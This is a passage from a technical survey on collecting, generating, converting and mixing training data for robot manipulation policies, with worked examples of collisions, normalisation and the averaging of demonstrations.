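These numbers describe a human hand, and most robots have a different one. Retargeting means finding a robot motion that matches the human motion as closely as possible. A common formulation is

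$$q_t = \arg\min_{q\in Q}\ \sum_i w_i\,\lVert f_i(q)-p_{i,t}\rVert^2$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is the position of the person's wrist or a fingertip at time $t$, after conversion to the robot's coordinates, and $f_i(q)$ is where the matching part of the robot would be with joint angles $q$. The weight $w_i$ sets how much each point matters, and $Q$ contains the joint angles within the robot's limits. If a large mismatch remains even at the best solution, the robot cannot reproduce that movement, and developers can discard it. For a simple gripper, they can use the distance between thumb and index finger to set the opening.

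Developers can retarget the data before training, as Wang and colleagues do with their gripper paths, or retarget the model's output. The model in *EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) learns to predict human wrist and hand movements, which software then converts into robot actions. Its training ends with a few robot demonstrations. Some developers avoid hand tracking. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, DreamDojo infers a general code for what changed between video frames, which lets it train on 44,000 hours of first-person video without recorded actions. But it predicts video, and needs data from a particular robot to connect that code to motor commands.

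EgoDex's own benchmark measures how far a model's predicted hand path lies from the recorded path, and involves no robot. The average error was about four to five centimetres. *TrAct* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) later combined the dataset with robot data, pretraining a policy on 150,000 trajectories from EgoDex and 76,000 from DROID.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later studied how to train dexterous robots on a larger collection of human video. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Robots Learn Skills from 20,854 Hours of Human Video* reports that the model's prediction error fell by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by a given factor. According to Labellerr's *How NVIDIA EgoScale Trains Robots Using Human Hand Movements*, the team trained the model first on the human video, then on 50 hours of human data and four hours of robot data, recorded on the same tabletop tasks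 from matching camera angles. They then fine-tuned it on the target robot.

In September 2026, the company Lightwheel released EgoSuite-Open100K, which has 100,000 hours of first-person video (Paxton, 2026, *Ep#102*). NVIDIA released Human-1M in November, according to the blogger Andrew O'Shei (2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*), who cites a post on X by the company's robotics account. The public release has 100,000 hours, taken from an internal collection of a million. It includes head and hand tracking and written descriptions, but O'Shei notes that video of human hands lacks the joint torques, touch signals and motor limits of any particular robot.

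### The same hand path with a different arm

Suppose someone records themselves hanging a cup on a hook under a wall shelf, and a robot then follows the same hand path. The hook is 80 centimetres in front of the robot's shoulder and at the same height. The shelf is 15 centimetres above the hook, and its front edge is 50 centimetres from the shoulder. The robot's upper arm and its forearm, including the gripper, are each 50 centimetres long. The gripper moves straight towards the hook.

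When the gripper reaches the hook, the elbow must be 50 centimetres from both the shoulder and the gripper. If the arm bends in a vertical plane, the elbow must be 40 centimetres forward and 30 centimetres above or below the hook, because $40^2 + 30^2 = 50^2$. A person with the same proportions would let their elbow hang down, so their forearm would approach the hook from below and stay clear of the shelf.

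An arm mounted on a table often works with its elbow raised, to keep it away from the tabletop. With the gripper at the hook, the height of the forearm above the hook at a distance $x$ from the shoulder would be

$$z(x) = 30 - 0.75\,(x-40), \qquad 40 \le x \le 80$$

with all lengths in centimetres. At $x=60$, this gives 15 centimetres, the height of the shelf, so the forearm would have to pass through the board. In practice, it would hit the front edge on the way in. The forearm's centre line meets the edge when the gripper is about 62 centimetres from the shoulder, still 18 centimetres short of the hook, and a real forearm's thickness would bring the collision sooner.

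A filter for joint limits, singularities and self-collisions could accept this motion, because the arm can reach every pose and never touches itself. The software would also need the shelf's shape and its position relative to the robot's base to detect the collision. The UMI recording has no robot base, so someone has to choose its position. Replaying the path on a robot would reveal the problem only if the team had put a shelf in the same place. The robot could avoid the shelf by lowering its elbow if there was space below, but the recorded hand path doesn't show that it should. A camera pointing at the fingers probably wouldn't show the forearm approaching the edge either.

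### Forces, contacts and delays

A person can rest a wrist against a shelf, feel the contact and move away without harm. The recording might show a slight change of path, but not the force of the contact or the torques that a robot's motors would have produced. Some newer UMI grippers have force sensors in the fingertips, which measure how hard the fingers press on an object but not contact elsewhere, such as a bump against the robot's elbow.

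People can probably pass closer to a vase with their own hands than when teleoperating a heavy arm, so these recordings may contain more close passes. But a gap that was safe for a human wrist may be too small for a robot's motor housing, so anyone using the data to study near-misses would have to recalculate the distances for the robot's body.

The recordings also omit the robot's delays. A robot acts on an image that is already slightly old, and its arm takes time to carry out a command. Chi and colleagues found that individual hardware delays range from a few to hundreds of milliseconds.

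The researchers measured each delay on the robot, aligned its sensor readings in time, discarded predicted actions that were already out of date and sent the remaining commands early. When the robot tossed objects into bins, 105 of 120 throws succeeded with these corrections and 69 without them. For the slower tasks, they also ran the policy at half the speed of the human demonstrations, which made the robot's movements smoother.

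## Generating trajectories in simulation

A physics simulator calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it move. Simulated trajectories include the joint angles that hand-held recordings lack, and nobody has to reset the scene between attempts. Developers generate these trajectories by adapting human demonstrations to new scenes, by combining scripted skills with a motion planner, or by letting an agent learn through trial and error.

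### Adapting human demonstrations

*MimicGen* (2023) takes a few human demonstrations of a task and the pose of each relevant object, and produces demonstrations of the same task in other layouts. According to *SoftMimicGen* (2026), a person or a simple rule first cuts each demonstration into segments, each tied to one object. In "Put the mug on the shelf", one segment covers grasping the mug and another covers placing it. Software then moves the objects, and shifts and turns each segment so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the object. It joins the segments, runs the result in the simulator and keeps the attempt if the task succeeds.

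*MESA* (2026), a framework for testing how well robots generalise, gives the calculation as

$$T_{\text{rel}} = T_o^{-1}\,T_e, \qquad \tilde T_e = \tilde T_o\,T_{\text{rel}}$$

where $T_o$ and $T_e$ are the recorded poses of the object and the gripper, $T_{\text{rel}}$ is the gripper's pose relative to the object, and the tilde marks poses in the new scene.

Suppose that, seen from above, the mug stands at (50, 20) centimetres with its handle pointing along the x-axis. The gripper takes the handle at (58, 21), facing 180°, back towards the mug. Its relative position is therefore 8 centimetres along the handle and 1 centimetre to the side. In the new scene, the mug stands at (30, 40) and has turned 90° anticlockwise, so the new gripper position is

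$$\begin{pmatrix}30\\40\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}29\\48\end{pmatrix}$$

The gripper now faces 270°, and its height stays the same because the mug is still on the table. The software repeats this calculation for every time step in the segment. An earlier point on the approach, at (70, 21) in the recording, becomes (29, 60). If the new scene has a vase at (29, 54), the gripper will run into it, because the calculation uses only the mug's pose.

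MimicGen generated more than 50,000 demonstrations across 18 tasks from about 200 human demonstrations. In one comparison, a policy trained on 200 demonstrations generated from 10 human ones performed about as well as a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations.

Many attempts fail, for instance because the new pose is out of the arm's reach. *DemoStream* (2026) measured a 35% success rate for a standard implementation of MimicGen, and *MESA* leaves out tasks with a success rate below 10%. Awkward tasks and layouts will therefore tend to be scarce in the resulting data. *ReinforceGen* (2025) notes that the trajectories generated by MimicGen and its successors also lack variety because they all derive from the same few recordings.

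The calculation also assumes that the object is rigid. A towel changes shape as it crumples, so it has no single pose to measure from. *SoftMimicGen* represents such an object as a set of points, estimates how the points have moved relative to one another, and bends the gripper's path to match.

### Scripted skills and a motion planner

The second method needs no demonstrations. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 3D models of robots, rooms and objects, along with information on where a gripper can hold each object. A user then lists the skills a task requires, such as "pick" and "place", and says which arm performs each one.

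Each skill is a short program that reads the current poses of the robot and the object and returns a few target poses for the gripper. For "pick", these are the poses just before, during and just after the grasp. The motion planner cuRobo fills in the joint movements between them, and the simulator checks whether the whole sequence works. Only successful attempts go on to the slow step of rendering camera images. The output is a set of trajectories with images, instructions, robot states and actions in the LeRobot format.

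To add variety, the software changes the lighting, swaps objects for others of the same kind, shifts the cameras by up to five centimetres and picks each grasp at random from the 40 best candidates.

The dataset covers four kinds of robot, 70 tasks and 227 indoor scenes. Yu and colleagues, who used it to train their video model, count 637,498 trajectories and 7,434 hours. Eight consumer graphics cards produce about 210 hours of data a day, so they would take about five weeks to generate the whole dataset. By comparison, collecting DROID's 350 hours took 18 physical robots a year. At the reported cost of less than \$0.003 per episode, the simulated dataset would cost under \$2,000, although this presumably excludes the work of building the models and writing the skills.

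Planning can also produce better demonstrations than adaptation. *DemoStream*, which uses a planner, succeeded in over 90% of its generation attempts. Its demonstrations were less than half as long as MimicGen's, and a policy trained on them succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained on MimicGen's. The developers ran this comparison themselves, using MimicGen's default settings. According to *ReinforceGen*, planning systems have mostly been limited to grasping and moving objects, because skills that involve a lot of contact are difficult to model.

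### Logs of reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. A developer supplies a simulated scene and a rule for calculating the reward. The output can be a log of the whole training process, including thousands of early attempts, or a set of rollouts from the trained agent. Developers who want demonstrations need the trained agent's rollouts. The full log contains many more failures, but an untrained agent's random movements probably look little like the mistakes of a VLA that has learned from people.

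*OneDemo* (2026) trains an agent from a single demonstration and runs it in randomised layouts to generate data. Policies trained on these data averaged 99.6% success across nine two-armed tasks. The published figure for DexMimicGen, a two-armed version of MimicGen, was 76.3% with the same amount of data. The paths in OneDemo's data varied less relative to the objects, which probably made them easier to imitate.

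An agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If it is rewarded only for getting the mug onto the shelf, it loses no reward by pushing the vase aside and may even finish sooner.

### Comparing InternData-A1 with real data

Tian and colleagues tested whether simulated data could replace real data in pretraining. They pretrained a model with the architecture of $\pi_0$, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, on InternData-A1 alone, then fine-tuned it and the official $\pi_0$ in the same way. On 49 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, their model succeeded 60% of the time in tidy scenes and 26.5% in cluttered ones, compared with 55% and 20% for the official model. On physical robots, their model's success rate was about six percentage points higher on five tasks and about the same on four dexterous tasks.

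This comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Physical Intelligence has not released its dataset, so Tian and colleagues had to use the official model as it was, and the company may have trained it for a different length of time or in a different way.

Their comparison with public datasets is better controlled. They pretrained the same architecture for the same number of steps on each one.

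| Pretraining data | Type | Simulated tasks, tidy | Simulated tasks, cluttered | Sorting rubbish, physical robot | Passing a bottle, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Real | 32.5% | 11.0% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| AgiBot World | Real | 52.5% | 12.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| RoboCasa | Simulated | 50.0% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| InternData-A1 | Simulated | 60.0% | 26.5% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

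InternData-A1 led in every column, but it beat AgiBot World at passing a bottle by only one attempt in 30. Its lead at sorting rubbish was much larger, probably because that is one of its own tasks, with more than 13,000 trajectories. RoboCasa nearly matched AgiBot World in simulation but did far worse than any other dataset on physical robots, which shows that testing only in simulation can mislead. Tian and colleagues attribute InternData-A1's better transfer to its realistic images and larger size.

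They also compared simulated and real demonstrations as fine-tuning data. For sorting rubbish and wiping up a stain, 200 simulated episodes worked about as well as 200 real ones. Flipping packages and picking objects by instruction took about 1,600 simulated episodes to match 200 real ones. All four tasks were already in the pretraining data, so a new task might need more simulated episodes. The camera views and the robot's joint commands had to match the real setting closely, but the backgrounds and lighting did not.

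### RoboCasa365's human and generated data

*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) tests MimicGen-style data more directly, because it has human demonstrations from the same simulator. People teleoperated a simulated Franka arm on a wheeled base through 300 kitchen tasks, 100 times each, totalling 404 hours. The 2,500 kitchens combine 50 floor plans, modelled on American homes for sale, with 50 sets of appliances and finishes. For 60 single-skill tasks, MimicGen turned the 100 human demonstrations of each into 10,000, adding 1,615 hours. Another 208 hours of human demonstrations, from 50 tasks in ten other kitchens, are for fine-tuning.

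The original *RoboCasa* (2024) reported that policies improved steadily as the amount of generated data grew. Nasiriany and colleagues found no benefit when they added generated data to a broad set of human demonstrations. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the target data, a model pretrained only on human demonstrations succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 35.9% for one pretrained on both human and generated data. With all the target data, the figures were 52.5% and 51.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

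They blame the uneven quality of the generated trajectories. The generated data may also have crowded out the demonstrations that taught the model to combine skills, since it made up 80% of the pretraining hours and contained no multi-step tasks. With a tenth of the target data, success on single-skill tasks barely changed (57.0% without generated data, 56.9% with it), but success on multi-step tasks absent from pretraining fell from 32.3% to 22.7%.

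Generating data in more kitchens did help. When the researchers used MimicGen to produce data for 17 tasks, success in unfamiliar kitchens rose from 29.6% with 5 scenes to 39.6% with 25 and 44.7% with 2,500.

They also tested a physical arm on four kitchen tasks. A model fine-tuned on 140 real demonstrations succeeded 61.8% of the time, and one that also trained on simulated data, with images re-rendered to match the real cameras, succeeded 79.8% of the time. The result supports adding simulated data to a small real dataset, but it does not show how many real demonstrations simulated data could replace, because both models trained on all 140.

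### Learning without images

Some simulated datasets leave out images and contain only states and actions. UniTraj covers 80 simulated environments in this form. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *WestWorld*, combined it with nine real-robot datasets from Open X-Embodiment, from which they took the states and actions of robot arms. Their model learns

$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_{1:t},\,a_{1:t})$$

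which is the probability of the robot's next state, given its states and actions so far. A policy chooses an action, whereas this model predicts what the action will do.

To handle robots with different numbers of joints, the software treats each measurement as a separate channel, scales it and sorts its values into bins. It also gives the model a description of how the robot's parts connect. During training, the model learns to assign high probability to the bin that each later measurement falls into.

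Such a model can learn how joints respond to commands, how a robot's weight affects its movement and how its parts move together. Wang and colleagues tested it on three systems absent from its training data, without further training. For the Franka arm, the average error was 0.077 on the normalised scale, a large improvement on the 0.122 of the best earlier method. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, 0.077 would be about 14° for a joint with a range of 180°. An error of that size could easily put the gripper on the wrong side of a vase.

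A program can plan with the predictions by trying several sequences of commands in the model and choosing the best. It could also reject commands likely to exceed a speed or joint limit. It could protect the vase only if the recorded states included the vase's position.

Training without images can also prepare a VLA for later stages. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), whose pretraining data include simulated trajectories, first trains the part of the model that produces actions, using only an instruction and a description of the robot. This part learns what movements usually go with "pick up the red cup" before a later stage teaches it to find the cup in an image.

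### Exact positions, contacts and harmless failures

At every time step, a simulator has the exact pose of each object and a list of the objects in contact, but this information is useful only if developers save it. Nasiriany and colleagues list stored signals that include the instruction, images, actions and the poses of the robot's base and gripper, but not object poses or contacts. A user would probably have to replay the actions in the simulator to recover them. Tian and colleagues record descriptions of the objects and let users save additional signals when generating data.

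Failures in simulation break nothing, and a program can return the scene to exactly the same state afterwards. Yu and colleagues produced the alternative actions that improved their video model's predictions by restoring states from 500 LIBERO demonstrations and then making the robot stop, reverse, move randomly or open its gripper at the wrong time. This turned less than two hours of demonstrations into 32,000 short segments totalling about 57 hours. In the segments they analysed, the gripper touched an object or a fixture 90% of the time.

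### Where simulated physics misleads

A simulator may correctly predict that the arm hits the vase and still get the force wrong. Suppose the contact behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$, and the moving part of the arm has an effective mass $m$ and speed $v$. The peak force is then

$$F_{\max} = v\sqrt{mk}$$

For a mass of 2 kilograms moving at 0.5 metres per second, a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre produces a force of about 71 newtons, and a stiffness of 1,000,000 produces about 707. The arm's path would look almost the same in both cases, because the contact surfaces give way by only 7 millimetres in the first and 0.7 in the second. A developer who chose the wrong stiffness might not notice from the images, even though the vase could survive one impact and shatter in the other.

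Policies can transfer well to physical robots despite this kind of error. Tian and colleagues suggest that transfer works partly because many tasks tolerate approximate contact. A policy can place a cup successfully whether the simulated gripper squeezed it with 5 newtons or 15, but that difference can determine whether the grip violates a force limit.

Soft objects and liquids need further approximations. InternData-A1 represents clothes as flexible meshes and liquids as particles, and reports that tying shoelaces and threading a needle remain hard to simulate. A simulated cup may spill nothing when tilted to an angle at which real water would spill. The dataset's object library contains no people. A simulated person would need to reach, step back and get in the way as real people do, and even then the force of a collision would be uncertain.

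### Filtering for success and for safety

In the mug example, the gripper hits a vase on its way to the handle. If the mug still reaches the shelf, a filter that checks only whether the task was completed will keep the trajectory as a demonstration. A planner that avoids obstacles would prevent this collision if its scene model included the vase. It might still pass within a few millimetres of the vase, because it leaves only as much room as its settings require.

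Suppose a generator makes 1,000 attempts, of which 350 succeed, and the arm hits the vase in 70 of those. Filtering only for success produces a dataset in which 20% of the demonstrations are unsafe. Also requiring no contact with the vase leaves 280 demonstrations, so the generator needs about a quarter more attempts to produce the same amount of data. The extra attempts take little compute in simulation, and some generators already enforce explicit constraints. A contact test is also more trustworthy than a force limit because it depends less on the simulated stiffness.

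The 70 collisions are worth saving separately, with a label and the time of contact. They are unsuitable for behaviour cloning, but testing a program meant to detect unsafe successes requires examples like these.

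## Converting, filtering, labelling and mixing datasets

Developers rarely train a model on raw robot recordings. They convert the files to a common format, rescale the numbers, delete unwanted stretches, attach captions and decide how often to sample each dataset. Any of these steps can remove information that a safety check would need. *Qwen-VLA* documents its procedures in detail, as do Zhang and colleagues, who built A1. Their choices show what could happen to a seven-second recording of a Franka arm carrying a cup past a vase.

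### File formats and frame rates

RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets), the format of Open X-Embodiment, stores an episode as a series of steps, each with an observation, an action and markers for the start and end of the episode. LeRobot stores robot states and actions in a table with one row per frame, camera images in video files, and the robot type and frame rate in a separate description. Both formats can store contacts and object positions, but neither requires them. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes object states in its dataset of over 50,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering a simulated Franka arm from a web browser.

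Conversion also sets the number of rows per second. At ten rows a second, a 30-millisecond touch on the vase has a 30% chance of coinciding with a row. *Qwen-VLA* keeps each dataset's original control frequency and states it in a text prompt, along with the robot's name, its arms and the number of future actions to predict. The model needs the frequency because 16 actions cover about a third of a second at 50 rows a second and over three seconds at five.

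### From joint angles to hand movements

Robots with different joints need a common way to represent actions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* uses relative hand movements for all arm actions, as UMI does, and aligns the axes of the robots' hands so that moving forward is recorded with the same numbers on every robot. *Qwen-VLA* uses both joint angles and hand movements without converting one to the other, and pads the shorter lists of numbers with zeros, which the loss ignores.

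Converting joint angles to hand movements discards the elbow's position, which hand-held recordings never include. For example, an arm with two 40-centimetre links that move horizontally can pull its hand back from 64 to 48 centimetres in front of the shoulder with its elbow bent to either side. The elbow moves from 24 to 32 centimetres away from the line between shoulder and hand, but the converted action is the same 16-centimetre backward movement whether the elbow bends left or right. An elbow that bends left would hit a vase standing 32 centimetres to the left of that line, and the converted actions would not show the collision.

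Some datasets contain robot states but no commands. *Qwen-VLA* estimates the missing actions by subtracting each state from the next. If an operator commanded a gripper pressed against a heavy vase to move one centimetre forward, and the gripper did not move, the true action would be one centimetre but the estimated action would be zero. The estimate would not show that the robot was pushing.

### A worked normalisation

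Training works better when all action values have a similar range. For each action dimension in each dataset, *Qwen-VLA* finds the 1st and 99th percentiles, $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$, and rescales every value $a$ to

$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a-q_{01}}{q_{99}-q_{01}}-1$$

It then clips the result to the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose the percentiles for forward movement per step are −2 and 3 centimetres. A movement of 1 centimetre becomes 0.2. If the operator snatches the hand back 4 centimetres to avoid the vase, the formula gives −1.8, which is clipped to −1. That value converts back to a retreat of only 2 centimetres, so the model learns to pull back half as fast as the operator did. Clipping affects about 2% of values in each dimension, and sudden retreats and rebounds are probably common among them.

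The scale also differs between datasets. If another dataset has percentiles of −0.5 and 0.5 centimetres, a movement of 0.5 centimetres becomes 1 there and 0 in the first dataset. Two datasets from the same type of robot at the same frequency could have identical prompts despite this difference. Zhang and colleagues leave robot states unnormalised across datasets so that the model learns consistent physical behaviour for each robot.

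### Filtering and smoothing

*Qwen-VLA* removes recordings with missing or corrupted frames, almost no movement, or unusual lengths. Zhang and colleagues remove corrupted episodes, extreme outliers, long idle stretches and segments in which the robot moves slowly. Neither list includes a test for collisions.

Removing idle frames saves computing time, but sometimes a robot should stand still. If a person reaches across the table, the arm should wait until the hand has gone. A filter for static frames would delete the wait and leave a recording in which the arm approaches the person and continues without stopping. A filter for slow movement could also remove a careful pass beside a vase.

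Zhao and colleagues filter out failed attempts and physically implausible jumps, then smooth the remaining trajectories and resample them from 5 to 20 rows a second. This reduces average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by 81%. When they replayed the trajectories, all of the raw ones completed the task, but only 86.2% of the processed ones did. The processing must have removed some movements the task needed, and the same smoothing could make a path cut a corner around an obstacle. Axis Robotics' *Axis Task 74 Sample Dataset* contains raw and smoothed trajectories for a pouring task, so other researchers can compare them.

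### Automatic captions

To label more than 100,000 hours of recordings, Xiaomi's team cut each trajectory into segments of equal length. A vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then described how the grippers and objects changed during each segment. This avoided having to find where one action ended and the next began, but a fixed cut can separate a grasp from the lift that follows. For post-training, the team used clips that people had cut.

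The caption replaces the instruction $l$ in the behaviour-cloning loss, so a wrong caption teaches the model a real movement under the wrong description. Suppose 900 segments show a gripper moving a cup, 100 show it moving a vase, and the captioning model confuses the two objects 10% of the time. It will label 180 segments "vase", 90 of which show the cup. A policy that fits these data would reach for the cup half the time when someone asked for the vase, even though 90% of the captions were correct. *Qwen-VLA* discards trajectories whose instructions do not match the movement, which should catch some of these errors.

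A correct caption can still omit damage. "The cup moves from the table to the shelf" is true even if the arm tipped over a vase on the way. If the caption also mentioned the vase, the model could learn to associate that movement with a different request.

### Sampling weights

Developers then decide how often each source appears in a training batch. *Qwen-VLA* gives these shares for its pretraining data:

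| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Robot manipulation, real and simulated | 74.2% |
| Navigation | 7.5% |
| First-person recordings of people | 6.0% |
| The team's own simulated trajectories | 3.7% |
| General images and text | 3.4% |
| Locating objects in images | 2.5% |
| Questions about driving scenes | 2.4% |
| Detailed captions of actions | 0.2% |

These shares differ greatly from each source's share of the total hours. The team's own recordings of physical robots, just over 1,000 hours, provide about 20% of the mixture. Public robot datasets, with over 10,000 hours of real recordings plus simulated data, provide about 54%. Training therefore draws on an hour of the team's own recordings roughly four times as often as an hour of public data. The team's simulated trajectories total more than 14,000 hours but provide only 3.7% of the mixture.

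Zhang and colleagues give every dataset the same chance of selection, then balance the robots within each one. If they used RoboMIND and AgiBot World in full, each of RoboMIND's 107,000 trajectories would appear about nine times as often as each of AgiBot World's million. Developers could use the same method to show a model more close passes, if these were labelled.

### Variety and volume

Controlled comparisons of robot datasets remain rare, according to Gao and colleagues, but the most consistent finding is that variety matters more than volume. In the main experiment, summarised in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), Lin and colleagues (2025) varied the numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations respectively, or roughly 50 per pair. Policies trained in 32 environments, with one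 object and 50 demonstrations in each, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places. Lin and colleagues trained each policy for a single task, so their results do not show how to mix data for a general model.

*HubEgo-100K* also summarises a similar result from Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$. The developers kept the number of unique training samples fixed and varied the number of locations they came from, from 3 to 104. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with more locations, and the 104-location model performed nearly as well as one trained on data from the test homes. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that adding scenes also reduced prediction error on human recordings of two tasks, although lower prediction error does not reliably mean that a robot will succeed more often.

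Results differ on which kind of variety helps most. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) compared ways of choosing a pretraining subset. When the test changed both objects and surroundings, a model pretrained on randomly chosen episodes scored 0.28, compared with 0.22 for episodes selected by task and 0.15 for episodes selected by scene. The researchers interpret this as evidence that varied scenes matter more than varied skills. In *SimFoundry* (2026), by contrast, adding related tasks to simulated training data produced the largest average improvement, 40%. Those tasks shared objects or movements with the target task, so they were probably more useful than an arbitrary selection of skills.

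*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) varied scenes and objects separately in simulation. Varying objects helped more overall than varying scenes, but the paper recommends varying whatever the policy will have to handle. Training on one or four objects made one version of the policy worse than the original, while training on eight made it better. If the advice applies to safety, demonstrations meant to teach clearance should vary the size and position of the vase as well as the cup. These experiments measured task performance or prediction error, so they do not show whether more variety reduces collisions.

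### When data from other robots hurts

More varied data can also make a policy worse, though a robot with few recordings has more to gain from other robots' data. Gao and colleagues report that RT-1-X, a model trained on Open X-Embodiment, outperformed the original methods on four of five small datasets but did not surpass the specialist RT-1 on large ones.

*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) separated the effect of mixing robots from the effect of poor data. With expert recordings of walking robots, a shared model matched models trained on one robot each. With many suboptimal recordings, four-legged robots benefited from sharing, but the two-legged Unitree H1 and G1, which had little data from similar bodies, did much worse than when trained alone. Neither mixing robots nor using poor data caused this drop by itself, so the researchers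 attribute it to the combination.

Human recordings can help in pretraining but may not replace robot data in later training. In *EWAM* (2026), pretraining on human data raised success on 50 simulated robot tasks from 36.2% to 66.9%. On a physical pouring task, a robot-pretrained policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts after training on 90 robot episodes, and in 4 of 10 after training on 60 robot and 30 human episodes. The pouring result is weak evidence because each policy had only ten attempts, and the second also trained on fewer robot episodes.

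Some mismatches between datasets have simple remedies. For each of three tasks, *SPACE* (2026) combined 250 demonstrations from a UR5 arm with 20 from a Franka. Every training batch contained equal amounts of data from both robots, so each Franka demonstration appeared about 12 times as often as a UR5 one. *SPACE* also replaced the UR5's joint readings with zeros, because the same readings can describe a different pose on a Franka.

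Data from the same type of arm can still be a poor match. Zhao and colleagues gave $\pi_{0.5}$ additional pretraining on either AXIS or an equal number of trajectories from RoboCasa365, then fine-tuned both versions on LIBERO and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions. The AXIS version succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% without additional pretraining. They describe this gain as 5.8%, so they appear to report relative improvements. If their 37.3% lead over the RoboCasa365 version is also relative, that version succeeded only about 65% of the time. The additional pretraining on RoboCasa365 would then have lowered the success rate considerably, and much of AXIS's lead would come from that drop.

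### The dispute over imperfect demonstrations

The strict selection used to build RoboMIND and InternData-A1 suits behaviour cloning because behaviour cloning copies whatever it is given. But strict selection can also remove useful variety, as it probably did with the faster operator's demonstrations in the T-shirt experiment.

Axis Robotics (2026), the company behind AXIS, argues in a sponsored press release that noisy demonstrations work as training data if enough different people make uncorrelated errors, because the errors average out. Its evidence is the improvement on LIBERO-Plus. But Zhao and colleagues removed failures and smoothed the remaining demonstrations before training, so the result is weak evidence about training on raw, noisy data. They also did not compare AXIS with the same number of expert demonstrations.

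The company also cites steady improvement with more data, with overall success rising from 84.7% with a quarter of AXIS to 85.7% with half and 88.8% with all of it. The number of tasks grew along with the number of trajectories, so the effects of variety and volume can't be separated. Individual results were less steady. For example, success with changed camera views fell from 77.5% with a quarter of the data to 68.8% with half.

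Failed attempts can be useful without serving as examples to imitate. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a reward model, which scores how well a robot does a task in a video. Their dataset, RBM-1M, contains over a million trajectories, including failures with no label for how far the robot got. During training, software pairs a failure with a successful demonstration of the same task, and the model learns to rank the success higher, so nobody has to score the failure.

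To test whether failures helped, they trained versions of the model on simulated LIBERO tasks and measured how well each ranked attempts at unfamiliar tasks. A perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.63 when trained only to estimate progress in successful demonstrations, 0.74 when also trained on comparisons, and 0.92 when the comparisons included 1,929 failures. On physical trajectories from new settings, the corresponding scores were 0.31, 0.54 and 0.64.

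The full reward model then guided reinforcement learning on a physical arm. After about 45 minutes, success on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for the best earlier reward model. Liang and colleagues also used the model to pick the 100 most relevant segments for a task from an unlabelled collection. For two tasks, policies fine-tuned on these segments succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best competing selection. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the competing selections to small amounts of failed or unrelated data. The project therefore supports using failures to train a reward model, but selecting data carefully to train a policy.

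Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$ uses operators' corrections, like those in the box-folding data. Liang and colleagues list it among models with a value function, which estimates how far the robot is from completing its task. The estimated distance should grow as the arm goes off course and shrink after the operator takes over, so training can favour the recovery. But if the arm brushes the vase without delaying the cup, the distance barely changes.

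### Do independent errors average out?

Suppose $n$ people steer the hand past the vase from the same position, and each person's sideways error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If 100 people each make errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and those errors are independent, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.2 centimetres. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.25, that figure rises to about 1 centimetre, and adding more people barely reduces it. AXIS's contributors all work through the same browser interface, so they may well misjudge depth in similar ways. Errors within a trajectory are not independent either, because a hand that has drifted towards the vase starts its next movement from there.

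Averaging can also produce a bad policy from good demonstrations. Suppose the vase has a radius of 5 centimetres, and half the demonstrators pass 15 centimetres to the left of its centre and half pass 15 centimetres to the right. A policy that predicts a single position and minimises squared error will predict the average, which is the centre of the vase. The mean squared error of that prediction is 225 square centimetres, compared with 450 for either safe route. If 60% of demonstrators pass on the left, the average moves only 3 centimetres to the left, and the hand still hits the vase.

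One version of A1 minimises absolute error, which favours the median. If the demonstrations split 60:40 between the two routes, it would choose the more common one and avoid the vase. If they split evenly, every position between the routes gives the same error, including the centre of the vase. The problem arises where the demonstrator's route cannot yet be predicted from the images and robot state.

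### Objectives that keep the two routes apart

A policy can avoid averaging by learning several possible actions. *LaST-R1* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) sorts action values into bins and predicts a probability for each. The model can give "left" and "right" half the probability each and the middle none. But it predicts all the bins for a sequence of actions in parallel, so it could choose left for one step and right for the next unless its earlier internal reasoning determines the side.

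*Qwen-VLA*, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* and one version of A1 use flow matching. During training, software mixes a recorded action $Y_0$ with random noise $Y_1$:

$$Y_\tau=(1-\tau)Y_0+\tau Y_1$$

The network learns to predict the direction $Y_1-Y_0$ from this mixture. To produce an action, it starts with new noise and moves in the opposite direction over several steps. Some starting values lead to the left route and others to the right.

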